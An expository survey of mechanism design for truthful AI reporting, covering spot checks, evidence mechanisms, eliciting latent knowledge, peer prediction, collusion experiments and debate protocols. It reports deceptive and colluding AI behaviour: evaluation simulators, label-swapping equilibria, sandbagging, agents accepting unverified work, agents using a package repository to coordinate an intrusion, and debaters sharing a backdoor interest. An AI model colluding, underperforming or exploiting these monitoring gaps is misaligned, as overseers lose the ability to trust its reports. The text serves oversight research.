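No other equilibrium exists. If a system understates its rate and is not checked, it loses more than the gap of ε, so even with the bonus it gets less than its true rate, while a truthful system always expects at least its true rate. If it is checked, it loses because the scoring rule is proper. So no system understates. Now suppose some systems overstate, and take the highest rate that any of them falsely claims. Every system that really has this rate also claims it, so the rate has too many claims. No higher rate has an excess, so the evaluator is certain to check the overstating system,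 which would have done better by reporting its true rate.

The same reasoning works as iterated dominance, even if the systems randomise. Once understatement is ruled out, no system can profit by falsely claiming the highest rate, then the next highest, and so on. With three possible rates, three rounds of deletion are therefore enough.

In this mechanism's equilibrium, every report is exactly true and every grade is too high by exactly ε. Here ε is the size of the grading error, whereas in virtual implementation it is the probability of getting the wrong outcome. The evaluator can choose a smaller ε, but then κ must be larger, and a checked system's grade depends even less on its claim.

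That weakens incentives that are already small. Suppose a 0.7 system claims 0.9 and a 0.5 system claims 0.7. The evaluator checks only the claims of 0.9, so the 0.5 system gets 0.8 instead of 0.6. The 0.7 system gets about 0.787 and would gain only about 0.001 by reporting truthfully. Two copies of a model that aimed to maximize their combined grade would accept this arrangement, since one draws the evaluator's checks away from the other.

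The counts also have to be exact. If the evaluator wrongly thinks two of the six systems have a rate of 0.9, one of the weaker systems can claim 0.9 without triggering a check. Knowing only the average count doesn't prevent this. If each of 100 systems independently has a 10 percent chance of belonging to the top group, the group's actual size typically differs from ten by about three.

### Evidence that exists only in some states

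With the right kind of evidence, an evaluator can get the truth from agents with state-independent preferences without investigating in advance. For example, a reviewer can produce an input that crashes the patched program only if the patch has that flaw. There may be no comparable proof that a patch is sound, but evidence for one of the two answers is enough.

Banerjee and colleagues call an aim *measurable* if, whenever the evaluator wants different outcomes in two states, at least one agent has different evidence in those states. (Abreu and Matsushima's condition of the same name concerns preferences and beliefs.) Banerjee and colleagues prove that an evaluator can fully implement an aim in Nash equilibrium, whatever the agents want, if and only if the aim is measurable. The theorem covers mixed equilibria and assumes payments, finitely many states, and at least two agents who know the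 state and can each present all their evidence at once. The mechanism is finite and simple, since each agent only names a state and submits evidence.

In one example, a government will allow a building project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. A construction firm always wants to build, and an environmental organisation always wants the project scrapped. Both know that the threat is medium. The firm has research that rules out a low threat, and the organisation has no evidence. If the threat were high, both could prove it.

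Banerjee and colleagues classify lies by who can refute them. If the organisation claims "low", its lie is *other-refutable*, because the firm has the research to disprove it. The same claim by the firm is *self-refutable*, because only the firm can disprove it. "High" is *nonrefutable*, since neither has evidence against it. The government acts on the firm's claim, and four payments discourage the lies. The amounts below are for two agents who each gain less than 1 from any change of outcome:

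| Payment | When an agent owes it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | The other agent's evidence disproves its claim, and its own evidence doesn't disprove the other's | 5, to the other agent |
| Missing support | One of the agents hasn't shown all the evidence it would have if the claim were true | 2 |
| Cross-check | The two claims disagree about what evidence the agent itself has | 1 |
| Withholding | Any claim lacks full support | The share of states that the agent's own evidence leaves open |

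If the organisation claims "low", the firm can earn 5 by showing its research, and the organisation can avoid paying by switching to "medium". If either agent claims "high", neither can show the proof that both would have if the claim were true, so the claim lacks support. The withholding payment gives the firm a reason to show its research, because doing so cuts what it owes from 1 to 2/3. "Medium" then has full support, and the agent that claimed "high" can save 2 by switching to it, while losing less than 2 from the change of outcome and the cross-check together.

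The remaining case is the firm's claim of "low". The organisation now claims "medium", and unless the firm shows its research, the organisation's claim lacks support and the withholding payment applies. If the firm does show the research, it contradicts its own claim. The mechanism deliberately has no fine for this, because it is designed primarily to bring out the evidence. Instead, the firm owes 1 under the cross-check, because the organisation's claim implies that the firm has the research and the firm's claim implies that it doesn't. The firm gains by switching to "medium", since a larger project is worth less than 1 to it. In equilibrium, both agents tell the truth and neither pays anything.

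With three reviewers, the refutation payment is 7. Suppose all three have found an input that crashes a flawed patch, but they call the patch sound and don't reveal the input. Any one of them can then earn 14 by revealing it (7 from each of the other two), while acceptance is worth at most 1. Banerjee and colleagues show that much smaller payments are enough if the evaluator is willing to use lotteries.

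The refutation payment, like any payment between agents, has no effect on copies of one model that care only about their combined reward. The evaluator also has to know what evidence would exist in each state, and the agents must not be able to forge it. The evaluator can detect a forged crash report by running the input itself. But a back door may be so well disguised that no reviewer can demonstrate it, in which case the evidence is the same for a sound patch and a flawed one, and the aim is not measurable.

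### Eliciting latent knowledge

Spot checks, scores and payments for evidence reward an agent for reporting truthfully. But AI developers often want to train a system on questions they can check and then rely on its answers to questions they can't, when there may be no reward or fine. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to honestly report what it believes in those cases too.

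*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the diamond through a camera, but some of the AI's plans are too complicated for them to follow. One plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI has to take the tampering into account to predict what the camera will show, so in some sense it knows about the tampering. The developers therefore train it to answer questions, using simple cases where people can tell what happened.

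Two different ways of answering would earn the same reward in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the AI knows into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that. If people label every training case correctly, the two give identical answers in training and differ only in cases where a person would be fooled.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem. Its main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about temperature but not one about sunshine, which the reports don't record. The AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, because sunshine affects the other measurements. But the developers can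 only reward its answer according to their own best guess.

An honest agent gives the answer that it considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator*, Friedl and colleagues' more general version of the human simulator, gives the answer that the evaluator will mark as correct. Suppose the developers infer sunshine from warm, dry weather, and they are right on every day in the training data. The AI later receives reports from a region where smoke often hides the sun on warm, dry days, and it can recognise the smoke from patterns in the measurements. When smoke hides the sun, the honest agent says that the sun isn't shining, but the simulator says that it is, because the developers would think so.

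Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Formally, the theorem applies to training strategies that are *indifferent* between capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training may produce any agent that earns the maximum expected reward in every training situation. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training.

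The proof compares two goals. One gives a reward of 1 for the answer that is most probable on the agent's information, and the other gives a reward of 1 for matching the evaluator's verdict. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals during training. An agent that pursues the matching goal perfectly in every situation therefore earns the maximum training reward, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent repeats the mistake, while an honest agent would give a different answer. The training strategy may therefore produce a dishonest agent, and this could not be detected from the training data.

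Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. An honest agent would lose reward whenever it contradicted a predictable mistake. Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful, because an agent that can't anticipate them may still earn the most reward by giving its own best guess.

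### Does "with certainty" leave room for a probability?

The theorem is compatible with a probabilistic guarantee. It establishes that training *may* produce a simulator, but does not give the probability. A method that produced honest agents in 99 out of 100 training runs would not contradict it.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which describes what developers know about training. It doesn't imply that training is equally likely to produce either agent. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that translation would be the most natural way for a system to answer, since it must already understand the situation to make its predictions. But they also thought it unclear which of the two agents training would find. To get a guarantee, developers would need to show that their method favours honest agents, and by how much. They can't show this from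 rewards alone, because both agents earn the same reward.

Researchers could get some evidence from experiments by choosing questions whose answers they know, training many systems with an evaluator that doesn't know the answers to the hardest ones, and counting how many systems give the true answers where that evaluator would be wrong. The resulting estimate would apply to systems and questions of that kind, and might not carry over to more capable systems. Researchers could also base the feedback on both the system's behaviour and its internal workings. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and Friedl and colleagues suggest it as a direction for research.

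Even a proven 99 percent would be a different guarantee from the one in virtual implementation, where the evaluator's lottery makes a new draw for each question. Here the only draw happens when the developers train the system. If that draw turns out badly, the system repeats the evaluator's mistake on every question the evaluator gets wrong, so asking it again or asking copies of it doesn't help.

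Spot checks can reduce the number of such questions. If developers investigate a random sample of the answers a system gives in use, and train it on the results, a simulator has to predict what a thorough investigation would find, not just what a quick look would suggest. It would still be a simulator, but it would answer falsely only where the investigation would go wrong. In the vault, developers might send someone in to examine the diamond, which works only if that person can tell a real diamond from a fake.

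## Can AI systems keep one another truthful without an answer key?

When nobody can check the correct answer, an evaluator may still be able to compare several reports on the same question. If two reviewers have examined the same patch, what one found is evidence about what the other found, so the evaluator can reward each for a report that fits or predicts the other's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this method, called *peer prediction*, in 2005 for feedback that nobody can verify.

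Peer prediction is meant to make honesty an equilibrium with higher scores than the others, in the hope that the reviewers will settle on it. It can't get rid of the bad equilibria when the reviewers care only about their scores.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose 80 percent of patches are sound, two reviewers each judge 90 percent of patches correctly, and their errors are independent. An honest reviewer reports what it found, even when its finding is wrong.

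The simplest protocol gives both reviewers a point whenever they agree. Honest reviewers agree on 82 percent of patches, because both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. But reviewers that always say "sound" agree on 100 percent. If 95 percent of patches are sound, honesty isn't an equilibrium. When one reviewer finds a flaw, there is only a 36 percent chance that the other found one too, so the first is more likely to earn the point by saying "sound".

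The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting chance agreement, which it measures by comparing the reviewers' reports on *different* patches. Honest reviewers call 74 percent of patches sound, so their reports on different patches match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5 percent of the time.

| What the reviewers do | Agreement, same patch | Agreement, different patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |
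| Both always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is honest, one always says "sound" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| One is honest, one swaps the labels | 18% | 38.5% | −0.205 |
| Both swap the labels | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |

More generally, let reviewer i say "sound" with probability a_i when it has found the patch sound, and with probability b_i when it has found a flaw. The expected score is then

0.205 · (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂).

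If one reviewer is honest, the other scores highest by being honest too, and any carelessness lowers the score in proportion. The problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that two reviewers that both call sound patches flawed and flawed patches sound score exactly as high as two honest ones.

### Swapped labels

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that changing the scoring rule cannot remove this problem if the evaluator doesn't know how common each finding is. For any such protocol and any way of relabelling the findings, there is a possible world in which relabelling them scores at least as well as reporting them honestly.

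A protocol that bases payment only on reports cannot always pay honest reviewers strictly more than reviewers who swap the two labels. Suppose reviewers in world A find 74 percent of patches sound, and world B is its mirror image, where they find 74 percent flawed. Honest reviewers in A send the same reports as label-swappers in B, so the protocol must pay them the same. Likewise, label-swappers in A earn the same as honest reviewers in B. If honest reviewers always earned strictly more than label-swappers, honest reviewers in A would earn more than honest reviewers in B. By the same reasoning, honest reviewers in B would earn more than honest reviewers in A, which is a contradiction.

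Such a protocol can guarantee at most that reports are truthful *up to relabelling*, meaning that they match what the reviewers found after some fixed renaming of the labels. An evaluator that takes reports with swapped labels at face value is wrong about 90 percent of patches.

A little outside knowledge lets the evaluator distinguish an honest reviewer from one that swaps the labels. If the evaluator knows that most patches are sound, it can infer that a reviewer calling only 26 percent of them sound has swapped the labels. Checking five patches would also distinguish the two kinds of reviewer about 99 percent of the time.

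But this assumes that the reviewers use the same labels for every patch. Suppose the evaluator can check only half of the patches, and the reviewers can tell which half. They report honestly on those and swap the labels on the rest. They still agree on 82 percent of patches, but now half of all their reports are "sound", so chance agreement falls to 50 percent and their score rises from 0.205 to 0.32. This is also an equilibrium. The evaluator can remove the gain by scoring each half separately, but swapping then earns the same score as honest reporting, and the evaluator's checks still don't reveal it.

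In Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism, each agent reports its own finding and predicts what the others will report. The protocol rewards each agent for agreeing with others, but it rewards the group when agents with different findings disagree. Agents that coordinate their answers end up agreeing, which lowers the group's reward. Honesty therefore yields a strictly higher reward than any other equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy, except relabellings. With enough agents, no equilibrium of any kind yields a much higher reward than honesty.

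Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because people would need extreme coordination to do it. This argument is weaker for copies of one model, which share whatever convention the model has learned.

### A score built from determinants

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and several others, called discriminators, each judge whether an answer is correct. The protocol splits a batch of questions into two groups. For each pair of discriminators and each group, it counts how often they gave each combination of verdicts and takes the determinant of the resulting two-by-two table, which is

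(both "correct") × (both "incorrect") − (only the first "correct") × (only the second "correct").

The payment is the product of the two groups' determinants. Suppose in one group of four questions, two discriminators both say "correct" twice and "incorrect" once, and on the fourth question only the first says "correct". The determinant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. If they agree on all four questions in the other group, with three "correct" and one "incorrect", the determinant is 3 and each earns 6. A discriminator that always gives the same verdict has a row of zeros in its table, so the determinant is 0 and it earns nothing.

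Chen, Zhu and colleagues call honest reporting a dominant strategy, but their proof makes an exception for relabelling. If the first discriminator swaps its labels while the second reports honestly, the determinants become −2 and −3. Their product is still 6, so the first discriminator loses nothing by swapping. The agreement score in the table above would have penalised the swap.

The result also assumes that each discriminator uses the same strategy for every question, and that the discriminators' findings are independent once the true answer is fixed. The paper defends independence by noting that the models run separately, but they can still have learned the same mistakes. If our two reviewers were copies that always made the same errors, they would agree on every patch and their agreement score would be 0.385, nearly twice that of the independent pair.

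Reviewers may also share information unrelated to the question. Suppose half of all patches are longer than 100 lines, and both reviewers call only the long ones flawed. They agree on every patch, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the agreement score is 0.5 instead of 0.205. The expected determinant payment is about six times what honest reviewers would earn. The evaluator could score long and short patches separately, but it would have to identify every such feature in advance.

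Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the discriminators converge to an honest equilibrium if they adjust their answers in small steps and the models stay close to an honest starting point. The formula for our two reviewers suggests why the starting point matters. If both begin closer to swapping than to honesty, each raises its score by swapping more consistently, so small steps don't make them honest.

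In the experiments, three discriminators, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged answers to standard test questions. Their majority verdict was 87.0 percent accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0 percent under the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, it was 70.7 percent accurate, compared with 60.0 percent. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA, it was only 22.5 percent accurate, no better than guessing among four options.

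Most of the gain came from the weaker models. On ARC-Challenge, one of them rose from 57 to 86 percent, while the strongest model rose only from 83 to 85. This is useful, but none of the discriminators was trying to deceive, so the experiment mainly tests whether models can correct one another's mistakes.

### A very small model as the judge

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did test deceptive models. Their protocol uses a small language model, the *expert*, to measure how much one system's answer helps predict another's. The first system earns

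log P(other answer | its answer) − log P(other answer),

where the expert supplies both probabilities. Because the expert can assign a probability to any text, the protocol also works for long written answers.

In the patch example, an expert familiar with honest reviewers expects a report of "flawed" 26 percent of the time. After seeing one reviewer report "flawed", the expert expects the same report from a colleague 65 percent of the time. A reviewer who reports "flawed" and whose colleague then does the same therefore earns log(0.654/0.26), or 0.92. On average, honest reviewers earn 0.13 each, while a reviewer that always says "sound" beside an honest colleague loses 0.07.

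But if both reviewers always say "flawed", each earns 0.92 every time, seven times as much as for honesty, until the expert learns to expect "flawed" before seeing any report. After that, they earn nothing. Qiu and colleagues' theory therefore also rewards the expert for accurate predictions, using a proper scoring rule. They did not need these rewards in their experiments, where they used the experts as they were.

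The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same *prior*, or beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The protocol doesn't need this prior as an input. When the prior is shared, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff.

The second theorem drops the shared prior, which they consider unrealistic. Each participant and each expert has its own prior, drawn at random from the same population. If there are m experts and n participants, and both numbers are at least

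(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than ε by departing from honesty. Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how informative one answer can be about another, and L₀ limits how far the priors can differ. In the terms used so far, ε is the incentive slack.

With I₀ and L₀ both equal to 1, four possible answers, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the theorem's guarantee holds with about 1,500 experts and as many participants. For free text of up to 1,023 ASCII characters, the number rises to about 1.6 million of each, even if I₀ and L₀ stay at 1. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only a sufficient number. But the main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain that result.

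For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model. The second training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades that a judge with 7 billion parameters gave directly. But they had prepared all the pairs in advance, so the model could not search over many rounds for answers that exploit the score.

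Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. A model grading answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer scores got better at identifying deception as the size gap widened, and still worked when the larger model was more than 100 times the size of the smaller one. They explain that a weak expert has to rely on the other system's report, so a misleading report harms its prediction more than that of a strong expert, which can work out much of the answer itself.

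The same property makes peer scores unreliable when the expert is strong. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between peer scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so higher scores went to answers that were slightly more likely to be wrong. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. Average peer scores were closely correlated with average accuracy in mathematics, barely correlated in the humanities, and negatively correlated in general knowledge. An evaluator that has a trustworthy judge of similar ability to the models being tested should probably use it, and keep peer scores for models that are much stronger than any such judge.

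### Free rewards and hidden abilities

Economists usually treat large payments as a cost, but a reward in AI training is only a number. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses this difference in a theory of AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. In the paper's model, an agent can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. For example, a system that can find 90 percent of planted bugs can pretend to find only 60 percent, but a system that can find only 60 percent can't pass a test that requires 90.

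Asking an AI system about its abilities may or may not help, depending on how ability and bias are related. In one analysis of *sandbagging*, where a system deliberately underperforms, the evaluator tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are less biased, the evaluator can do as well as if it knew the system's ability and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, testing gains nothing, and the evaluator should give every system the same permissions.

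With several agents, the evaluator can also score each agent's report about itself against the others' reports. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if an agent's possible types all have different beliefs about the other agents, the evaluator can make any behaviour the agents are capable of an equilibrium. The evaluator does this by multiplying a proper scoring rule by a large enough number and cancelling the agents' own preferences over actions.

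In their example, two agents always prefer to act, but the evaluator wants them to act only in a good state, which occurs half the time. In the good state, both agents see a high signal. In the bad state, one of them, chosen at random, sees a low signal. If an agent sees a high signal, there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent did too. If it sees a low signal, the other agent's signal is certain to be high. With either signal, telling the truth gives an agent an expected score 2/9 higher than lying does. The evaluator lets the agents act only if both report a high signal, so it gets the right outcome every time.

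But this is only one equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 always reports "high" and agent 2 always reports "low". Neither gains by changing its report, since agent 1's score would fall from 1/9 to −1 and agent 2's from 1 to 7/9. The agents then never act, and the evaluator gets the right outcome only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues seek only partial implementation here and call robust full implementation "important and left for future work".

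The reward may also have to be very large. If two types' beliefs about a colleague differ by one percentage point, deterring a lie that gains 1 unit requires multiplying the reward by 5,000. It isn't clear that such a large multiplier would work as intended in training, because common methods rescale rewards by their spread.

### Setting biased agents against each other

Bergemann and colleagues also give a construction with only one equilibrium. Suppose two models have access to a program's true crash rate, but one is biased toward overstating it and the other toward understating it. The evaluator doesn't know how large the biases are, but does know that the second model's is always twice as large as the first's. If the first model's preferred report is 3 points too high, the second's is 6 points too low.

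The evaluator makes each model's reward depend on the gap D between their reports. For this relation between the biases, the formula in the paper gives penalties of

(1/(3η) − 1/2)·D² for the first model and (2/(3η) − 1/2)·D² for the second,

where η is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. At η = 0.1, the penalties are about 2.8D² and 6.2D². Each model weighs its penalty against the square of the distance between its report and the figure it would like to give. In the only equilibrium, the first overstates the crash rate by 0.45 points and the second understates it by 0.45. At η = 0.01, both errors shrink to 0.045 points.

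A penalty for disagreement would normally bring the reports closer together but not to the truth. Here the second model has twice the bias but also faces about twice the penalty, and these effects balance at the true value. To set the penalties this way, the evaluator must know how the biases are related. If the second model's bias is −3 points instead of −6, the reports at η = 0.1 are too high by 1.3 and 0.7 points. Reducing η further brings the reports closer together, but both stay about one point too high. The method would also fail with copies of one model, because their biases point the same way. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards when the biases follow no known relation.

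### A weak monitor that chooses the rewards

In another example, a weak model monitors a strong one. The strong model reports a number θ between 0 and 1, with a bias b. The monitor can see b, perhaps by reading the strong model's written reasoning, but not θ. The monitor has its own bias, w. If it may choose any reward schedule for the strong model, it can replace b with w, so the evaluator always gets θ + w.

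The evaluator avoids this by limiting the monitor to a menu of schedules, one for each bias the strong model might have. Each schedule exactly cancels the corresponding bias. It also rewards two absurd answers, one far above the range and one far below, which attract the strong model only if the monitor chose the schedule for the wrong bias.

Suppose b is 0.3, w is 0.1 and the absurd answers are 1.8 and −0.8. If the monitor reports the true bias of 0.3, the strong model reports θ and the monitor loses 0.01, the square of its own bias w. If the monitor reports 0.2, the strong model reports θ + 0.1 when θ is below 0.9, which minimizes the monitor's loss. But when θ is higher, the strong model answers 1.8, which raises the monitor's expected loss to about 0.056, so the monitor reports the true bias. The evaluator needs to know only an upper limit on the size of w.

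An honest mistake has the same consequences as a lie. A monitor that misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.2 also causes an absurd answer one time in ten. The evaluator would notice an answer of 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an absurd action might do harm before anyone could stop it.

### Collusion

All these protocols reward agents partly for what other agents do, so agents can gain by coordinating. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. They tested groups of four participants with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the group was deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert resisted deception better, with mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive.

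Running agents separately doesn't always stop them from communicating. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents that were meant to be isolated used a package repository as a message board and coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Agents can also learn to collude without planning to. Luo and colleagues build on an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work over ten rounds. The rule is to accept the work only after reading its full log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. The reward depends instead on whether the verdict matches the quality of the work, and the work is correct about 87 percent of the time. Accepting blindly therefore earns 8.7 points on average, while following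 the rule earns 1.3. Across ten models, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 percent of runs.

The reward here depends on whether the work was really correct, so this isn't peer prediction. The agents' guesses were usually right, but they had stopped checking the work without being told to. A penalty for accepting bad work is hard to set because it has to grow as the agents get better. If a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty for accepting bad work has to be about 11 points when 87 percent of the work is correct, and 196 when 99 percent is.

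Luo and colleagues rewarded the evidence behind a verdict. In their training, an agent always loses a point for accepting work without the log, even if the work is correct. This reduced the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log from 65 to 1 percent, with no detectable loss of ability on the tasks. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained agent in the same position. However, the method needs a program that can verify whether the log arrived, and the training also used the correct answers to the tasks.

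Changing the incentives may not stop collusion once it has formed. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a version of the same game with three other models and told colluding pairs that the rewards had ended. The models still accepted each other's unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 percent of rounds. Equilibrium theory would not predict this, since it assumes agents respond to current incentives. Replacing one member of a pair stopped the collusion only when there was no reward. When rewards continued, the replacement often learned to collude too, even if it was a different model.

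Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion, and so did making real verification possible. Cahyono removed the limit on message length so that agents could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Partners that had been accepting everything accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

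## What does a finite debate guarantee?

Two systems that earn rewards for agreeing can both gain by coordinating. A debate removes that common interest, because one debater wins exactly when the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things. Since the number and length of the statements are limited, only finitely many debates are possible, so the game is a finite mechanism.

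The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater defends a patch by claiming that no input can crash a certain function. The critic names an input that would. The defender replies that an earlier check blocks this input, and the critic answers that an attacker can skip the check. Each statement narrows the dispute until the judge can settle what remains. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if both debaters play well, that line is evidence about all the others, because either debater would have chosen a better one if it existed.

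### What an ideal debate can settle

Irving and colleagues measured how much a debate adds to the judge's own abilities by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single system supplies an answer for it to check, it can settle those in NP. Each further turn lets it settle more questions, and with polynomially many turns a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

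One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose the defender claims 173. The defender must also state how many are below 512. If it truthfully says 97, its two claims imply that the upper half contains 76 primes. The upper half contains 75, so the critic picks that half. After ten halvings, only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Nobody could directly count the primes among numbers up to a thousand binary digits long, but the debate would need only about a thousand halvings.

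In this idealised game, the verdict is always right if both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and the judge makes the final check without error. The critic must know which half contains the lie, and it may have no way to find out except by counting. A critic with limited computing power may lose to an obfuscated argument whose flaw it can't find in time.

### Why a bad equilibrium can't change the verdict

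A debate is a zero-sum game. Suppose a truthful defender of a sound patch can win with probability at least 0.6, whatever the critic does. Then the defender wins with probability at least 0.6 in every equilibrium, because otherwise it could do better by switching to that truthful strategy. The same argument applies to a truthful critic of a flawed patch. More generally, all equilibria of a finite zero-sum game have the same expected result, so the expected verdict is the same even if debaters make false statements in some of them.

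Under the majority vote, no reviewer could gain by breaking a false consensus alone. In a debate, a wrong verdict always deprives one debater of a win, and that debater can act alone to challenge it. The two debaters also cannot make a deal that benefits both, because any increase in one's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount.

The argument fails if the debaters share an interest outside the game. Suppose the critic values a win at 1 but also values the acceptance of a flawed patch at w, perhaps because the patch contains a back door that both debaters want. If the critic objects and has a probability h of winning, its expected payoff is h + (1 − h)w. If it stays silent, its payoff is w. Objecting is better only if w is less than 1, whatever h is, so a more accurate protocol does not prevent this failure.

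Irving and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a capable system hacks the debate's software so that both debaters win forever. They also consider rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the game would then no longer be zero-sum, and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

### Debating with noisy judgments

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power for tasks that people could check by reading every step. In the simplest version, the defender writes out all of its work, the critic points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, the truthful debater always wins. The truthful debater needs to do the work only about once, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

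Human judgments are rarely so consistent. If you show the same line of code to many engineers, perhaps three quarters will call it safe. Irving and colleagues noted that such noise breaks the halving method, because a dishonest debater can choose a plausible outcome at each step and still produce a very improbable sequence. For example, a single coin flip can easily come up heads, but twenty heads in a row happen only about once in a million tries.

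In the version for noisy judgments, the debaters follow a written review procedure of T steps, some of which are questions for an engineer. The defender claims that if people carried out the whole procedure, it would end in "sound" at least two thirds of the time. The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. At each step, the defender reports the probability that the answer is "yes", given the answers to earlier steps. Suppose it reports 0.75.
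2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, such as 0.62 and 0.71. The protocol adds them and drops the whole number, which leaves 0.33.
3. If the result is no greater than the reported probability, the answer to this step is "yes". Here it is, and the debate continues from that answer.
4. The critic may instead dispute the report. The judge then puts this one question to many engineers. If the share who say "yes" differs from 0.75 by a set tolerance or more, the critic wins. Otherwise the defender wins.
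5. If the critic never disputes a report, the answer to the last step is the verdict.

The protocol gets the random numbers by questioning separate copies of the debaters, so neither can choose its number after seeing the other's. If either draws its number fairly, the result is uniformly random, and the other can't steer the debate by picking convenient outcomes. A debater can still misreport the probabilities, so the critic can dispute them.

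### Small errors that add up

The judge can't detect an arbitrarily small misreport, so the protocol works only if small misreports have small effects. Suppose the review has 100 questions and a patch passes only if every answer is "yes". If the true probability of each "yes" is 99.8 percent, a defender who reports 99.9 percent could raise the patch's chance of passing from 81.9 to 90.5 percent.

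Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such procedures with a *Lipschitz condition*. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers always changes the probability of the final result by less than K times the largest of those changes. In the example above, K has to be nearly 100. If the review instead consisted of asking an engineer one randomly chosen question and adopting the answer, K would be about 1, and the same exaggeration would gain the defender a tenth of a point.

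The protocol sets d at 150K, rounded up, and uses a tolerance of 1/(4d). To settle a dispute, the judge collects

r = 192d² · ln 100

answers to the disputed question. With K at 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, and r is nearly 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a constant amount of human judgment, which is accurate in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the review. But no evaluator will poll 20 million engineers about a line of code. A sharper statistical bound would reduce the number to about 3.3 million, and the version of the theorem that they formalised in Lean uses different constants. Relaxing the tolerance to 10 percentage points would cut it to about 900, but undetected misreports could then move the final result by as much as 30 points.

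The debaters also have to predict human judgment very accurately. In the proof, a truthful defender has a margin of 1/(8d), which is less than a tenth of a percentage point when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate knowledge of human judgment would be enough.

If the full review would end in "sound" at least two thirds of the time, a truthful defender wins with probability at least 3/5. If it would do so at most one third of the time, a truthful critic wins with probability at least 3/5. Most of the allowed 40 percent error comes from the review itself, which people would get wrong up to a third of the time. Undetected misreports add at most 1/150, and unlucky samples account for the rest. If the full review would end in "sound" 55 percent of the time, the theorem gives no guarantee, because people have no settled verdict in that case.

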